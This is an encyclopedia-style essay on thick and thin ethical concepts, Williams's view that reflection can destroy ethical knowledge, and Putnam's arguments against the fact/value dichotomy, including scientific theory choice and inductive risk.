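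This shows that the parts of a concept come before the whole, but the evaluative part need not be thin. Tappolet builds "courageous" from a description and "admirable", and denies that "good" comes before concepts like "admirable". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the evaluative part of "tactless" might be "bad in a certain way", and that specifying the way requires some description, such as that it concerns manners. Väyrynen also separates evaluation from description, by placing the evaluation outside the word's meaning, and he thinks neither thick nor thin concepts come first.

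Thin centralism doesn't entail separability either. If "cruel" is related to "bad" as "scarlet" is to "red", we must understand "bad" to understand "cruel", but we still can't divide "cruel" into "bad" and a separate description.

Thick centralism is harder to combine with separability, because if "good" is part of every thick concept, nobody could have a thick concept first and learn "good" from it.

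### Whether thick and thin differ in kind

All these views assume that we can tell thick concepts from thin ones. Samuel Scheffler questioned this in a 1987 review of Williams's book. He listed concepts that seem to be neither, including justice, fairness, impartiality, privacy, self-respect and envy. We learn less about an act when it is called "just" than when it is called "cruel", but more than when it is called "good". Scheffler suggested that the difference is a matter of degree, and called the division into thick and thin a considerable oversimplification. Scanlon supports the same conclusion with the example of rights to privacy, which seem to have a good deal of empirical content.

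Williams later agreed that an important class of concepts lies between the thick and the thin, but he can still hold that thick and thin concepts differ in kind, not just in degree. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that belief and disbelief differ in kind, even though each can be more or less firm and people can also suspend judgment.

One simple proposal is that thin and thick concepts differ in kind because thin concepts are purely evaluative and thick ones are partly descriptive. "Ought" is a problem for this proposal. Many philosophers accept that "ought" implies "can", so that if a lifeguard ought to save a swimmer, she is able to reach him, which is a descriptive matter. Dancy answers that a concept doesn't contain everything it implies. For example, "horse" implies "not a wombat" but doesn't contain it. But we can understand "horse" without having heard of wombats,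 while a person who saw no connection between what the lifeguard ought to do and what she can do might not understand "ought".

Kirchin tentatively suggests another difference between thin and thick concepts. Calling one of several holiday plans good leaves open that others are good too, but calling it the right one rules the others out. "Right" therefore adds to approval a claim about the alternatives, whereas calling a gift generous describes the gift itself. On this test, "just" is thick, though thinner than "generous". But whether a gift of £100 is generous may depend on what people in the giver's position usually give, so thick concepts can involve comparisons as well.

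Hare distinguished thick words from thin ones by asking which part of a word's meaning, the descriptive or the evaluative, would be more likely to survive a change in usage. He thought that the descriptive meaning of "generous" is more firmly attached than its evaluative meaning, and that the reverse is true of "good". Ebenezer Scrooge could use "generous" as a criticism and we would still understand him, but if he used it to describe people who keep all their money, we would think he didn't know the word. We understand a man who calls torturing his enemies "good", however appalling we find him, but if he used "good" to condemn people for helping others, we would probably misunderstand him. There are exceptions, such as "good effluent", which is a technical description in manuals on sewage disposal.

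Meanings can be attached to words more or less firmly, but Hare's test can still mark a difference in kind. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a child who is more attached to her mother than to her father with one who is more attached to her father. A third child may be equally attached to both, and "just" might be like that. We understand a slave-owner who calls slavery just, and also a cynic who admits that sharing the profits equally would be just but says that justice is for fools. However, the cynic could also say that being good is for fools. Hare would have to show that this use of "good" is ironic, meaning what other people call good, and that Scrooge's use of "generous" is not.

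Hare's test doesn't require a thick concept to have separate parts. We can restate it as whether listeners would be more confused if a speaker changed what he describes with the word or if he changed how he evaluates it. A difference of degree between thin and thick concepts also doesn't tell us which come first. Smith and Chappell both think that even the thinnest concepts are a little thick, but Smith is a thin centralist and Chappell is a thick centralist.

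## Williams on ethical knowledge and its loss through reflection

Bernard Williams thought that a society could manage without thin concepts, and that its members could still have ethical knowledge. In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy*, he argues that they might lose some of this knowledge if they began to ask whether their way of life was a good one.

### World-guided and action-guiding

Suppose a sergeant calls a soldier a coward for leaving his post, then learns that an officer had ordered the soldier to retreat. The sergeant has to withdraw the accusation, because cowardice is what Williams called a world-guided concept. It is also action-guiding, because if the accusation were true, the other soldiers would have a reason not to rely on this man in the next attack.

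Hare thought that a thick concept combines a description, which guides the word's application, with a prescription, which guides action. Williams accepts McDowell's argument against such descriptions. He also doubts that a prescription could explain how the concept guides action, because telling yourself to do something is not an obvious model for recognising that you have a reason to do it. The soldiers who stop relying on the coward think they are responding to what he is like, and they don't seem to be obeying an instruction they have given themselves.

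### What the members of an unreflective society know

Williams imagines a "hypertraditional" society whose members all use the same thick concepts and hardly ever reflect on them. Suppose the headman says that a young man is chaste. To know this, he must believe it, it must be true, and he must not be right by accident. A person who sees that a die has come up six meets the last condition, because if it had come up four she would have seen that instead. The headman can meet it too, because if the young man had been visiting a lover, the headman would have found out and judged differently. So if what he says is true, he knows it.

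Some philosophers would deny that the headman's statement can be true. If an observer from another culture thinks it is true, it seems she should be able to say for herself that the young man is chaste. But she won't, because she doesn't think in those terms. Williams compares her to a visitor at a school where the pupils call one building "Weeds" and only pupils may use the name. The visitor can't properly say "Robertson is at Weeds", but when a pupil says it, she can agree that it is true. Similarly, the observer can understand the headman's concept and see that he applies it correctly without using it as her own.

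Moore (2003), in *Williams on Ethics, Knowledge, and Reflection*, finds this comparison unhelpful and refers to an essay by Warren Quinn. The visitor can pass on what the pupil said by calling the building something else, whereas Williams thinks the observer has no other word for what the headman said. Moore prefers a comparison with tense. In 1960 people knew that nobody had walked on the moon. We can see that they knew it, but we can't truly make that judgment now. We can say that nobody had walked on the moon before 1969, but people in 1960 weren't thinking about 1969, so this may not be quite what they knew. The example makes it less strange that someone could recognise knowledge without being able to share it. Moore admits that the two cases differ, since we still have the concepts to say that nobody has walked on the moon, even though it would now be false.

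The headman's way of talking might also rest on a mistake. If he says that a witch killed the cattle, he is making a claim about causes, and we can call it false however carefully he followed the local rules for identifying witches. Perhaps "chaste" similarly implies that it is right to live in a certain way, which the observer denies. Williams thinks that whether it does depends on how we see the society. We may regard its members as trying to find out the truth about values, as early astronomers did about the stars. Their judgments will then have implications that they have never considered, many of them probably false, and they will know very little. Or we may regard their judgments as part of a way of life they have grown up in, without these wider implications, in which case they know a good deal. Surprisingly, then, they have ethical knowledge only if we do not see their ethical life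 as a search for objective truth.

### How reflection could destroy knowledge

Suppose people in this society believe sexual restraint brings good harvests. They discover that it doesn't, and some of them start to ask whether chastity is worth caring about. They may stop wanting to think of one another as chaste or unchaste. Moore explains that reflection has undermined beliefs that gave the concept its point, but has not shown the concept to be false, since only beliefs can be false.

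Williams concludes that "reflection can destroy knowledge". He means that people who can no longer use the concept can no longer form judgments with it, including true ones. He does not mean that the headman's judgment has become false, or that the headman never knew it. Moore reports that Williams thought modern societies had given up, lost hold of or drifted away from the concept of chastity over the past two centuries or less.

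According to Williams, reflection does not replace the ethical knowledge people have lost with new ethical knowledge, because it relies on thin concepts. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy connects this with his view that where there is knowledge, there can be helpful advisors. A friend who is good at recognizing cowardice may point out that a plan is cowardly when we had not noticed. But few people would say that abortion is probably wrong because a professor concluded that it was, if they could not follow the argument.

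People often lose knowledge by thinking too much. A juggler who attends to his hands may no longer know how to go on, but he could still learn to juggle and reflect at the same time. The loss that Williams describes is more serious, because people cannot recover a concept while they remember why they gave it up. Moore gives the example of a concept that people use to draw a distinction because they think it matches a genetic difference. Once they learn that there is no such difference, it is hard to see how they could confidently draw the distinction again. But Moore is more sceptical about this part of Williams's view than about the rest. It is not obvious whether people who give up a concept *cannot* return to it or merely do not.

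Williams did not recommend avoiding reflection. He thought that ethical knowledge is not necessarily the best state to be in, and that suppressing questions to preserve it would be disastrous. He compares this to the case of a woman who finds that having children has disrupted her life, and who can't regain her earlier state by killing them.

### Whether the knowledge is really lost

People who have left a strict religious community can often still apply its concepts (see section 4). A woman who has left such a community and no longer values sexual restraint might truly say, "Whether or not it's a good thing, my cousin is chaste." If Väyrynen is right that the evaluation comes from the word's use, she has dropped the evaluation but kept the concept, and she still knows what she knew about her cousin. Moore agrees that if thick concepts had a separable descriptive part, Williams's claim would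 be a needlessly paradoxical way of saying something harmless.

Williams could reply that the woman is now like the observer, and only means that her cousin is what the villagers call chaste. To defend this reply, he has to show that nobody can use a thick concept as their own without accepting its evaluation. It isn't enough to claim that "chaste" has no descriptive equivalent, since she can imagine the villagers' outlook without sharing it. Moore assumes something like the stronger claim when he says that using thick concepts involves practical commitments, but the woman seems to be a counterexample (section 12 returns to people who understand a thick concept and are not moved by it). Her grandchildren may be unable to tell who is chaste, but the knowledge will then have been lost because nobody taught them the concept, not because they reflected on it.

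The hypertraditional society may also be impossible. If people can't understand "chaste" without understanding "good", as some of the views in section 8 imply, then the headman already has a thin concept. And if being chaste entails being good in some way, an observer who sees nothing good in chastity has to say the headman was wrong. Reflection would then show that he never knew the young man was chaste, so it could not destroy his knowledge.

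Williams answers that judgments using very general concepts are essentially a product of reflection. The headman's people think it "all right" to live as they do, but only in the sense that they live that way without hesitation. His claim seems right about the question of whether a whole way of life is good, but less plausible about the word "good", which people also use without reflecting. It is hard to imagine parents who tell a child that she is brave or greedy, but never that she did well or badly. Williams could accept that the headman's people have such words, as long as calling someone chaste does not imply that chastity would seem good on reflection.

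Samuel Scheffler's examples of concepts that are neither thick nor thin, such as justice and fairness, raise a further doubt. Williams says that people who reflect on all of ethical life have to use its most general concepts, like "right", which are not world-guided. But someone who questions the village's sexual morality may ask whether it treats women fairly. The answer depends partly on the facts, so reflection might produce some ethical knowledge of its own.

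### The absolute conception of the world

Williams contrasts ethics with science by asking how we would explain agreement in each. Scientists might all come to accept a theory because things are as the theory says. People might also agree about how to live, but Williams thinks the best explanation of their agreement would be different. For example, if the whole world came to condemn duelling, historians would probably mention courts, police and changing ideas of honour. They would not say that people had simply detected that duelling is wrong.

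Critics such as Richard Rorty objected that "how things are" is an empty phrase. Either we describe the world using our beliefs about grass and stars, in which case saying that it explains those beliefs hardly adds anything to them, or we set all our beliefs aside and have nothing left to describe it with. Williams replies that we can keep the beliefs that depend least on our own peculiarities. We have to drop "grass is green", because investigators with different eyes might not have the concept of green. He calls the resulting description the absolute conception of the world. Any competent investigators might arrive at it, however different they were from us, and it should help us explain how we arrived at it and why we also see the world in more local ways.

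We can know facts that lie outside the absolute conception. We know that grass is green, for example, and learning how colour vision works doesn't make us doubt it, because the explanation shows that our eyes give us reliable information about the physical world. An explanation of why the villagers think in terms of chastity would come from history and anthropology, and would show that the concept helps them find their way around their own social world. But it wouldn't settle whether that social world is a good one to live in, which is what people who question the concept want to know.

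### Putnam's dispute with Williams

Hilary Putnam denied that the kind of absolute conception Williams wanted was possible. In *Bernard Williams and the Absolute Conception of the World*, Putnam (1992) first questions whether colours depend on us. Roughly, a surface is green if it reflects little red light compared with light of other colours, which is true of grass whether or not anybody is looking. The boundaries of "green" are vague, but a second is not perfectly defined either, and nobody concludes from this that events don't take time.

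Putnam's main objection concerns meaning. Williams suggested that we can already sketch the absolute conception in the terms of physics. But Putnam argues that physics could at most predict which sounds and marks scientists will produce, and could not explain how these describe anything. Yet Williams defines the absolute conception as what different investigators would come to *believe*, and we have to interpret people's words to say what they believe. In an earlier book on Descartes, Williams had accepted that there is no fully determinate fact about what people's thoughts contain. If so, Putnam says, it may be true only from our own local perspective that there is an absolute conception, and "even Richard Rorty might agree with that".

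Williams answered in a lecture published in 2000, which *Reply to Bernard Williams' 'Philosophy as a Humanistic Discipline'* (Putnam, 2001) quotes at length. He agreed that meaning can't be reduced to physics, but did not see why the absolute conception had to include philosophy. He suspected Putnam of assuming that an absolute description would be better than any other, which he said was false because we need concepts rooted in our own culture and history to understand ourselves and our intellectual activities. Putnam replied that he had never assumed this. His point was that physicists can't describe the world as it is independently of us unless their words refer to things in it. In his view, the fact that "the earth" refers to a certain planet is as objective as the planet's distance from the sun.

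Williams can accept that we describe scientific agreement from our own perspective, since a description from one perspective can be about something that doesn't depend on it. A woman can say from her seat in a theatre that the stage is ten metres wide, though its width doesn't depend on where she sits. But this example only helps Williams if there is a definite fact about what she means. He would therefore do better to give up his earlier doubts about the contents of thoughts. He would then have to admit that physics leaves out some objective facts about meaning, whereas Putnam understood him to hold that the absolute conception describes the whole world.

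Even if Putnam is right, he has not shown that ethics is objective in the way Williams thought science was. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, his objection would only make science depend on a perspective too. The contrast between colour and chastity also doesn't require an absolute conception. Putnam himself remarks that we don't need elaborate metaphysics to see that valuing does not come from an organ like the eye. The contrast is less clear for other thick concepts. If we learnt that people mind cruelty because human beings depend on one another, we would have little reason to stop calling things cruel.

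### Knowledge without objectivity

These views affect how far we can judge other societies. Williams thinks that some outlooks, such as that of a medieval samurai, are no longer real options because nobody could live by them now without deceiving themselves. He proposes that in such cases we can suspend the question of whether the outlook was right or wrong, though he suspects that questions of justice may remain. Putnam objects that Nazism was not a real option for its Jewish victims, nor was their outlook a real option for the Nazis, so Williams would have to suspend judgment there too. But Williams only requires that *some* group could have adopted either outlook, and many Germans could have accepted Nazism or rejected it.

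Williams concludes that people's agreement in applying thick concepts "is certainly enough to refute the simplest oppositions of fact and value". If the headman knows that the young man is chaste, then people can know some evaluations to be true. This does not show that chastity is a good concept to live by. Williams thinks the only way to give ethics an objective basis would be to show, from what we know about human nature, that one kind of life is best for us. He doubts that anyone will succeed, because human nature seems to allow many ways of living. Success would show which thick concepts are best to use, but people who apply those concepts carefully would already have known which acts were brave or cruel.

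## Putnam on facts, values and the choice between scientific theories

Besides disputing Williams's account of science, Putnam argued that scientists can't decide which theories to believe without making value judgments. If so, anyone who dismisses all value judgments as subjective has to dismiss physics as subjective too.

In *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy and Other Essays*, Putnam (2002) traces this idea to the pragmatists, American philosophers such as Charles Peirce, William James and John Dewey. As an undergraduate, he saw his teacher C. West Churchman write on the blackboard that knowledge of facts presupposes knowledge of values. Putnam finds two claims in this slogan. The first is that people rely on value judgments whenever they justify a factual claim. The second is that we must regard these value judgments as capable of being right, because otherwise our factual claims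 will be subjective too. A non-cognitivist could accept the first claim and still deny that any value judgment is right.

### Distinctions and dichotomies

Putnam accepts that it is sometimes useful to distinguish ethical judgments from others. It is also useful to distinguish chemical judgments from others, but nobody infers that all non-chemical judgments have something important in common, or that every judgment must clearly be one or the other. A distinction becomes a dichotomy, in Putnam's sense, when philosophers insist that it applies to every meaningful judgment and settles some large question, such as whether people can discuss a subject rationally.

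Putnam thinks that "cruel" does not fit the dichotomy between fact and value. A parent who is told that her child's teacher is very cruel hears a criticism of the teacher. A historian can use the same word to describe a king and explain why his subjects rebelled. Hare and Väyrynen would both reply that the historian is only describing the king. Putnam's argument about science doesn't depend on who is right about "cruel", because it concerns how people establish any fact.

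### What the logical positivists meant by a fact

The logical positivists, a group of philosophers and scientists who met in Vienna in the 1920s and 1930s, did more than anyone to spread the dichotomy between fact and value. They sorted statements into three classes. Analytic statements, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", are true because of what the words mean. Synthetic statements say something about the world that observation can test. They held that everything else, including ethics, is strictly nonsense, though it may express feelings or influence people. Putnam complains that Rudolf Carnap, a leading member, dismissed ethics on the basis of the positivists' idea of a fact, without examining a single ethical concept in detail.

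Carnap's idea of a fact was at first close to Hume's, for whom a fact was something people could perceive. In 1928 Carnap held that every factual statement can be translated into statements about our own experiences. On this view, there is no fact that ingratitude is wrong, since nobody can perceive the wrongness. But nobody can perceive an electron either, and physicists were by then sure that electrons existed. Carnap relaxed his requirement in 1936 and again in 1938, when he accepted words like "electron" as long as the whole theory containing them helped to predict experience.

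Putnam argues that this change destroyed the basis of the dichotomy. Once a statement can be factual without matching anything we perceive, we can't exclude ethics just because nobody perceives wrongness. Carnap could answer that talk of electrons, unlike talk of wrongness, improves our predictions. But the doctrine that only predictively useful statements are meaningful doesn't improve our predictions either, so it is meaningless by its own standard.

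The requirement also excludes much of what historians write. Historians use "cruel" to make sense of how a ruler felt and acted, and of how other people saw him. The word is neither an observation term like "blue" or "hot", which Carnap thought we could apply after a very simple test, nor the name of a hypothetical quantity like electric charge. An essay review, *The Last Collapse?* (2022), objects that Putnam overlooks some interesting motives behind the positivist movement. The omission may be unfair to the positivists, but those motives don't make their account of facts easier to defend.

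### Black, white and red

W. V. Quine had already attacked the positivists' other dichotomy, between analytic and synthetic statements. He pointed out that scientists test their statements together rather than one at a time. Suppose a planet isn't where astronomers predicted. They may conclude that the law of gravitation is wrong, that an unseen body is pulling on the planet, or that somebody misread the telescope. They can't decide which belief to give up from the observation alone, and they may keep a principle partly because it is elegant or convenient. Quine therefore doubted that anyone could sort the sentences of physics into those true by convention and those that report facts. He compared our inherited beliefs to a pale grey fabric, "black with fact and white with convention", in which no thread is wholly one or the other.

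The economist and philosopher Vivian Walsh added that the positivists had not ruled out that the fabric was also red with values. Putnam wants this parallel between convention and value. He thinks Quine went too far in denying that there were any analytic truths, since "all bachelors are unmarried" is a plain, if trivial, example. Similarly, Putnam can admit that some judgments are plainly ethical and others plainly not.

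But Walsh says only that the fabric *might* be red with values. To show that it is, Putnam has to find value judgments in scientific work, and he finds them in the decision about which belief to give up.

### Kuhn's five values

Scientists call theories coherent, plausible, simple and sometimes beautiful. In *Beyond the Fact-Value Dichotomy*, Putnam says that these words guide action, as "kind" and "honest" do. When a physicist calls a theory coherent, simple and explanatory, she normally implies that her colleagues ought to accept it.

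The historian of science Thomas Kuhn gave the best-known list of such standards in his essay "Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice" (1977):

- *Accuracy.* What follows from the theory agrees with observations and experiments.
- *Consistency.* The theory doesn't contradict itself or other accepted theories.
- *Scope.* It explains more than the observations that prompted it.
- *Simplicity.* It brings order to phenomena that would otherwise seem unconnected.
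- *Fruitfulness.* It leads to new discoveries.

Kuhn used the example of Copernicus to show that these values can conflict. Until Kepler revised it, Copernicus's sun-centred system predicted the positions of the planets no better than Ptolemy's earth-centred one. Consistency favoured Ptolemy, because the physics of the day explained falling stones by assuming that the earth was at the centre of the universe. Simplicity favoured neither system if it meant less work in calculating a planet's position, but it favoured Copernicus if it meant using as few circles as possible to explain in outline why planets sometimes seem to move backwards. Two astronomers could therefore accept all five values and still choose different systems, because they weighed the values differently or understood simplicity differently. This is why Kuhn spoke of values that influence a choice rather than rules that determine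 it.

Several philosophers hoped to replace such judgments with a rule. Carnap spent years looking for a procedure that would calculate how well the evidence supports a hypothesis, but he could make it work only for very simple problems, such as estimating the proportion of red balls in an urn from a sample. Karl Popper's rule was to test every theory that observation could refute and to keep those that passed. The mathematician Jacob Bronowski told him that nobody has time to test them all, because so many crazy theories arrive in the post.

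Scientists also have to decide which observations to trust. Popper regarded the photographs of a 1919 solar eclipse as a crucial test of Einstein's theory that gravity bends light. According to Putnam, the photographs were poor, and they supported Einstein's figure, Newton's figure or twice Einstein's, depending on which photographs one trusted.

### Einstein's theory of gravitation and Whitehead's

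Putnam's favourite example is a theory of gravitation that the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead published in 1922. Putnam says it predicted the same familiar phenomena as Einstein's, including the bending of light and the peculiar orbit of Mercury. Yet physicists accepted Einstein's theory and rejected Whitehead's "fifty years before anyone thought of an observation that would decide between the two". Putnam infers that something like simplicity must have decided the matter.

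The history mostly supports Putnam. Gibbons and Will explain in *On the Multiple Deaths of Whitehead's Theory of Gravity* why Whitehead's theory was so hard to tell apart from Einstein's. The astronomer Arthur Eddington noticed in 1922 that both give exactly the same gravitational field around a single point mass at rest. In *Whitehead's Principle of Relativity*, the physicist J. L. Synge set aside Whitehead's philosophy to examine the formulas, and judged that they fitted the facts he used to assess Einstein's theory. The main difference is that Whitehead kept a fixed background geometry of space and time that nobody can observe. For decades, philosophers discussed whether choosing between the two theories requires aesthetic or philosophical considerations.

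In 1971 Clifford Will found a way to test Whitehead's theory. If the theory were true, the mass of our galaxy would make gravity on earth slightly stronger in some directions than in others. As the earth turned, the solid ground would rise and fall in extra tides, timed to its rotation relative to the stars instead of the sun. Sensitive instruments have found no such tides, and the theory implies tides at least 100 times larger than the measurements allow.

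Gibbons and Will describe four further tests that Whitehead's theory fails. One concerns the moon, whose exact orbit Putnam lists among the successes of both theories. Whitehead's theory predicts that the earth and the moon fall towards the sun at different rates, an effect about 400 times larger than laser measurements of the moon's distance allow.

Putnam's "fifty years" also needs correcting. In 1929 a physicist named Band claimed that Whitehead's theory grossly violated experiment. In 1954 G. L. Clark showed that, under the theory, two stars orbiting each other would accelerate as a pair with nothing pushing them, though nobody then knew of a pair that could be used to test this. So physicists had thought of observations that would distinguish the theories well before 1971, but they took about fifty years to make a decisive one. Most of them had preferred Einstein's theory long before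 that, and Putnam's argument depends on this earlier preference.

It is less clear that physicists preferred Einstein's theory for its simplicity. Putnam says it seemed a simpler way to get from Einstein's earlier work on relativity to an account of gravitation. But it also appeared six or seven years before its rival, and perhaps most physicists never compared the two and saw no need for a second theory that explained the same facts. Putnam could call this conservatism, which he also counts as an epistemic value. The example would then still show that physicists went beyond the observations, but not that they weighed the merits of the two theories.

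Events after 1971 may be better evidence for Putnam. A critic objected that the extra tides depend on how matter is distributed outside the solar system, so different effects might cancel out. Gibbons and Will recalculated the tides with a model of the galaxy that included its dark matter, and the result hardly changed. They concluded that only a "specific, fine-tuned distribution" of matter could hide the effect. They didn't rule out such a distribution, but they reasonably found it too implausible to take seriously. So even when a measurement seemed to settle the question, physicists relied on a judgment of plausibility. Some of Whitehead's sympathisers were still unconvinced. *Whitehead's Trilogy and the Curvature of Spacetime* (2007) argues that Will had not read Whitehead in any depth and had misunderstood his choice of units. But anyone defending the theory now has to explain away five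 separate failures.

### From epistemic values to ethical ones

Putnam acknowledges that epistemic and ethical values differ. People use epistemic values to arrive at a correct description of the world, whereas justice and compassion involve other concerns and also differ from each other. But he claims that the usual reasons for thinking ethical values are subjective apply equally to epistemic values.

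People in different cultures disagree about what is just, and there is no neutral method for settling the matter. They also disagree about which beliefs are plausible or coherent. The philosopher J. L. Mackie thought objective values would be "queer" because they would be facts that somehow determine what we ought to do. But if we ought to accept a theory because it is simple and coherent, then its simplicity and coherence are also facts that determine what we ought to do. We also have no sense organ for detecting either goodness or simplicity.

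Putnam thinks it is self-undermining to accept the comparison and conclude that scientific justification is also subjective or relative to a culture. A person who says that a theory is justified only by the standards of our culture treats it as a plain fact that our culture has those standards. To find out what they are, she has to interpret what many people say and do, which requires judgments of plausibility at least as difficult as those in physics.

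This seems a good answer to people who reject objective ethics only because ethical concepts are vague, disputed and hard to test, since the same argument would also rule out objective choices between scientific theories. But it doesn't show that any ethical judgment is correct, and there may be other reasons for doubt. Physicists who disagreed about Whitehead's theory could agree on what would count against it, and eventually they made the measurements, whereas people who disagree about whether chastity is good don't expect any measurement to settle it.

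Putnam replies that not every objective judgment describes some object. He thinks we can be right or wrong in mathematics without supposing that numbers exist somewhere and affect us. This removes one obstacle to objective ethics, but mathematicians usually agree about what counts as a proof, and nothing in ethics is as widely agreed on.

### Simplicity as a means to accurate prediction

A different objection is that simplicity and the other criteria for choosing theories are only tools. If simple theories tend to predict well, then a scientist's choice of the simpler theory is no more a value judgment than a carpenter's choice of the sharper saw.

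Statisticians can make this precise in some cases. When they compare models of the same data, they often use the Akaike information criterion:

AIC = 2*k* − 2 ln *L*

Here *k* is the number of adjustable parameters in a model, and *L* is its likelihood, which measures how probable the observed data are under the model with its best-fitting parameter values. A lower score is better. Suppose one model has two parameters and ln *L* = −50, and another has six parameters and ln *L* = −48.

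| Parameters | ln *L* | 2*k* | −2 ln *L* | AIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −50 | 4 | 100 | 104 |
| 6 | −48 | 12 | 96 | 108 |

The model with six parameters fits the data better, but the simpler model has the better score. A model with many parameters can fit accidents in the data that won't recur, so it tends to do worse on new data. Hirotugu Akaike proved in the 1970s that, under certain assumptions, this score estimates how well a model will predict new data from the same source. A scientist who doesn't care about simplicity can therefore still prefer the simpler model because she wants accurate predictions.

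This criterion works well for statistical models, but it doesn't explain the choice between Einstein's theory and Whitehead's. Gibbons and Will note that neither theory contains arbitrary parameters. Both also fitted the known data equally well, so the criterion would have given them the same score. If physicists found Einstein's theory simpler, they meant simpler in a sense that nobody has shown to improve predictions.

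Akaike's proof also assumes that the new data will come from the same source as the old. Scientists have to decide whether this is so by judging what is plausible given what they already believe. Putnam makes a general version of this point, which he credits to Roderick Firth. We can't check how often simple and coherent theories turn out to be true, because we have to use standards like simplicity and coherence to decide which ones did. Putnam admits that this makes our justification for the standards circular, but he thinks it is still good enough, and better than any we could give for relying on tradition or authority.

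Even where the mathematics applies, someone has to choose an aim. Another measure, the Bayesian information criterion, replaces 2*k* with *k* ln *n*, where *n* is the number of observations. Suppose there are 100 observations and the larger model fits a little better than before, with ln *L* = −44. Its Akaike score is now 100, which is better than the simpler model's 104. But on the Bayesian criterion the simpler model does better, with 109.2 against 115.6. Statisticians often recommend Akaike's criterion for making good predictions and the Bayesian one for finding out which of several models is true, but the data don't determine which of these aims a scientist ought to have.

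A non-cognitivist will deny that the choice of aim brings in values of the kind Putnam needs, and will say that scientists simply happen to want truth or good predictions and that their standards give reasons only to people who share the aim. Foot thought the same about morality in 1972. Putnam would answer that people who don't care whether their beliefs are true are making a mistake, not just expressing a different taste. That seems right, especially about beliefs on which other people's lives depend. But in those cases our reason for caring about the truth is partly ethical, so we can't use it to prove that ethical judgments are objective.

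### Whether the facts themselves depend on values

In his earlier work, Putnam sometimes made a bolder claim. At the end of "Beyond the Fact-Value Dichotomy" he says that "without values we would not have a world". Bergström (2002), in *Putnam on the Fact-Value Dichotomy*, criticises the books and articles from that period, and shows how Putnam's theory of truth at the time seems to turn every statement into an evaluation:

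1. "Snow is white" is true if and only if people in ideal conditions for judging the matter would be justified in accepting it.
2. They would be justified in accepting it if and only if they ought to accept it.
3. "Snow is white" is equivalent to "it is true that snow is white".
4. So "snow is white" is equivalent to a statement about what people ought to accept.

Bergström finds this conclusion remarkable. He thinks that if we define truth by what people ought to accept, we should give up the third step. A simpler solution is to reject the first step, as Putnam had done by 1994. We may well need epistemic values to find out whether snow is white, but snow would be white even if nobody had any values.

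Bergström also thinks that Putnam's opponents need to defend less than Putnam supposes. On his version of the dichotomy, no statement is both evaluative and purely factual, and the is-ought gap holds. He can allow that "Bill Clinton is a good president" is partly factual, since it implies that Clinton is a president, because he classifies any statement with some evaluative content as evaluative. He also allows that some evaluations may be true. Putnam's argument about theories doesn't refute this version, because physicists' admiration for Einstein's equations doesn't make the equations evaluative.

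Smit (2003) is harsher in *The supposed "inseparability" of fact and value*, calling most of the arguments against the distinction "either false or trivial". "Trivial" seems too strong for the argument about theory choice. Carnap went further than distinguishing factual from evaluative statements. He said that nobody can discuss values rationally, and he wanted a science that didn't depend on them. If physicists can't choose between theories without debating what is plausible, he was wrong about both.

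### Inductive risk

The values discussed so far are epistemic. Richard Rudner argued in "The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments" (1953) that scientists need ethical values as well. Evidence never makes a hypothesis completely certain, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner pointed out that we want much better evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers now call this the problem of inductive risk.

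Suppose a toxicologist has to declare a chemical either safe or harmful, and that wrongly declaring it safe would be nine times as bad as wrongly declaring it harmful. Let *p* be the probability that it is safe. The expected loss from declaring it safe is 9(1 − *p*), and the expected loss from declaring it harmful is *p*. She should therefore declare it safe only if *p* is greater than 9(1 − *p*), or 0.9. If both mistakes were equally bad, *p* would only have to be above 0.5. Two toxicologists who agree about all the evidence and put *p* at 0.85 could give opposite verdicts because they disagree about how bad it is to poison people compared with banning a useful product.

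Richard Jeffrey answered in 1956 that scientists shouldn't accept or reject hypotheses. The toxicologist should report that the chemical has a 0.85 probability of being safe and let other people decide what to do. She can't know every use they will make of her result, and no single threshold of evidence would suit every use. A factory that uses the chemical in sealed machines has less to fear from a mistake than a company that puts it in baby food. Rudner had anticipated this answer. He thought that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.85 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.85, and has had to decide that the evidence for that hypothesis was strong enough. Jeffrey could reply that being 85% confident of something isn't the same as accepting a further claim about probabilities.

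Heather Douglas showed in 2000 that the difficulty also arises much earlier in an investigation. Her main example is research on dioxins, toxic by-products of processes such as bleaching paper. In one study, researchers fed dioxin to rats and examined slices of their livers for tumours. Experts looked at the same slides in 1978, 1980 and 1990, and each time counted a different number of tumours. Some slides were borderline, and a pathologist who counts them as cancerous makes dioxin look more dangerous and may contribute to needless regulation. If she counts them as harmless, people may be exposed to something that gives them cancer. She has to decide how to classify them before anyone can calculate a probability that dioxin is dangerous.

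In principle, the researcher could follow Jeffrey and give a probability for each slide. That would help with the borderline slides, but researchers make many other such choices, such as which breed of rat to use and when to stop looking for errors. Jeffrey's answer seems right as an ideal, but no laboratory could attach a probability to every one of these choices and still finish the study.

According to Douglas, scientists may consider the consequences of a mistake when they decide how much evidence to require, but they must not believe something because it suits them. A pathologist, for example, must not call a tumour harmless because that would please a paper company. The line is sometimes hard to draw, because someone who wants a chemical to be safe can always demand more evidence that it is harmful. Bennett Holman and Torsten Wilholt (2022) call the task of separating legitimate from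 illegitimate influences of values on science the new demarcation problem, after Popper's problem of separating science from non-science.

Inductive risk gives ethical values a more direct part in establishing facts than Putnam's comparison with simplicity does. But it doesn't support his claim that value judgments can be objectively right. The nine-to-one ratio gives a threshold of 0.9 whether the ratio is a truth about how bad the two mistakes are or only a measure of how much the toxicologist minds them, and the chemical is equally poisonous in either case.

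## Thick concepts in scientific measurement

Some scientific findings contain an evaluation in the terms they use. When psychologists report that people with long commutes have lower well-being, they rely on some view of what makes a life go well for the person living it, and they can't get that view just by observing commuters. A toxicologist may also need ethical values to decide how much evidence to require, but the finding that a chemical causes liver tumours contains no evaluation.

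Alexandrova, in *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, calls such findings *mixed claims*. A mixed claim states a causal or statistical relation, and the definition of at least one of its terms presupposes a value judgment that is moral, political, aesthetic or prudential (about what is good for a person). Epistemic values don't make a claim mixed, so Einstein's theory of gravitation isn't mixed even if physicists chose it for its simplicity. In "Unemployment lowers well-being", both terms may presuppose value judgments, because people count as unemployed only if they are out of work involuntarily, and what counts as involuntary is partly a normative question.

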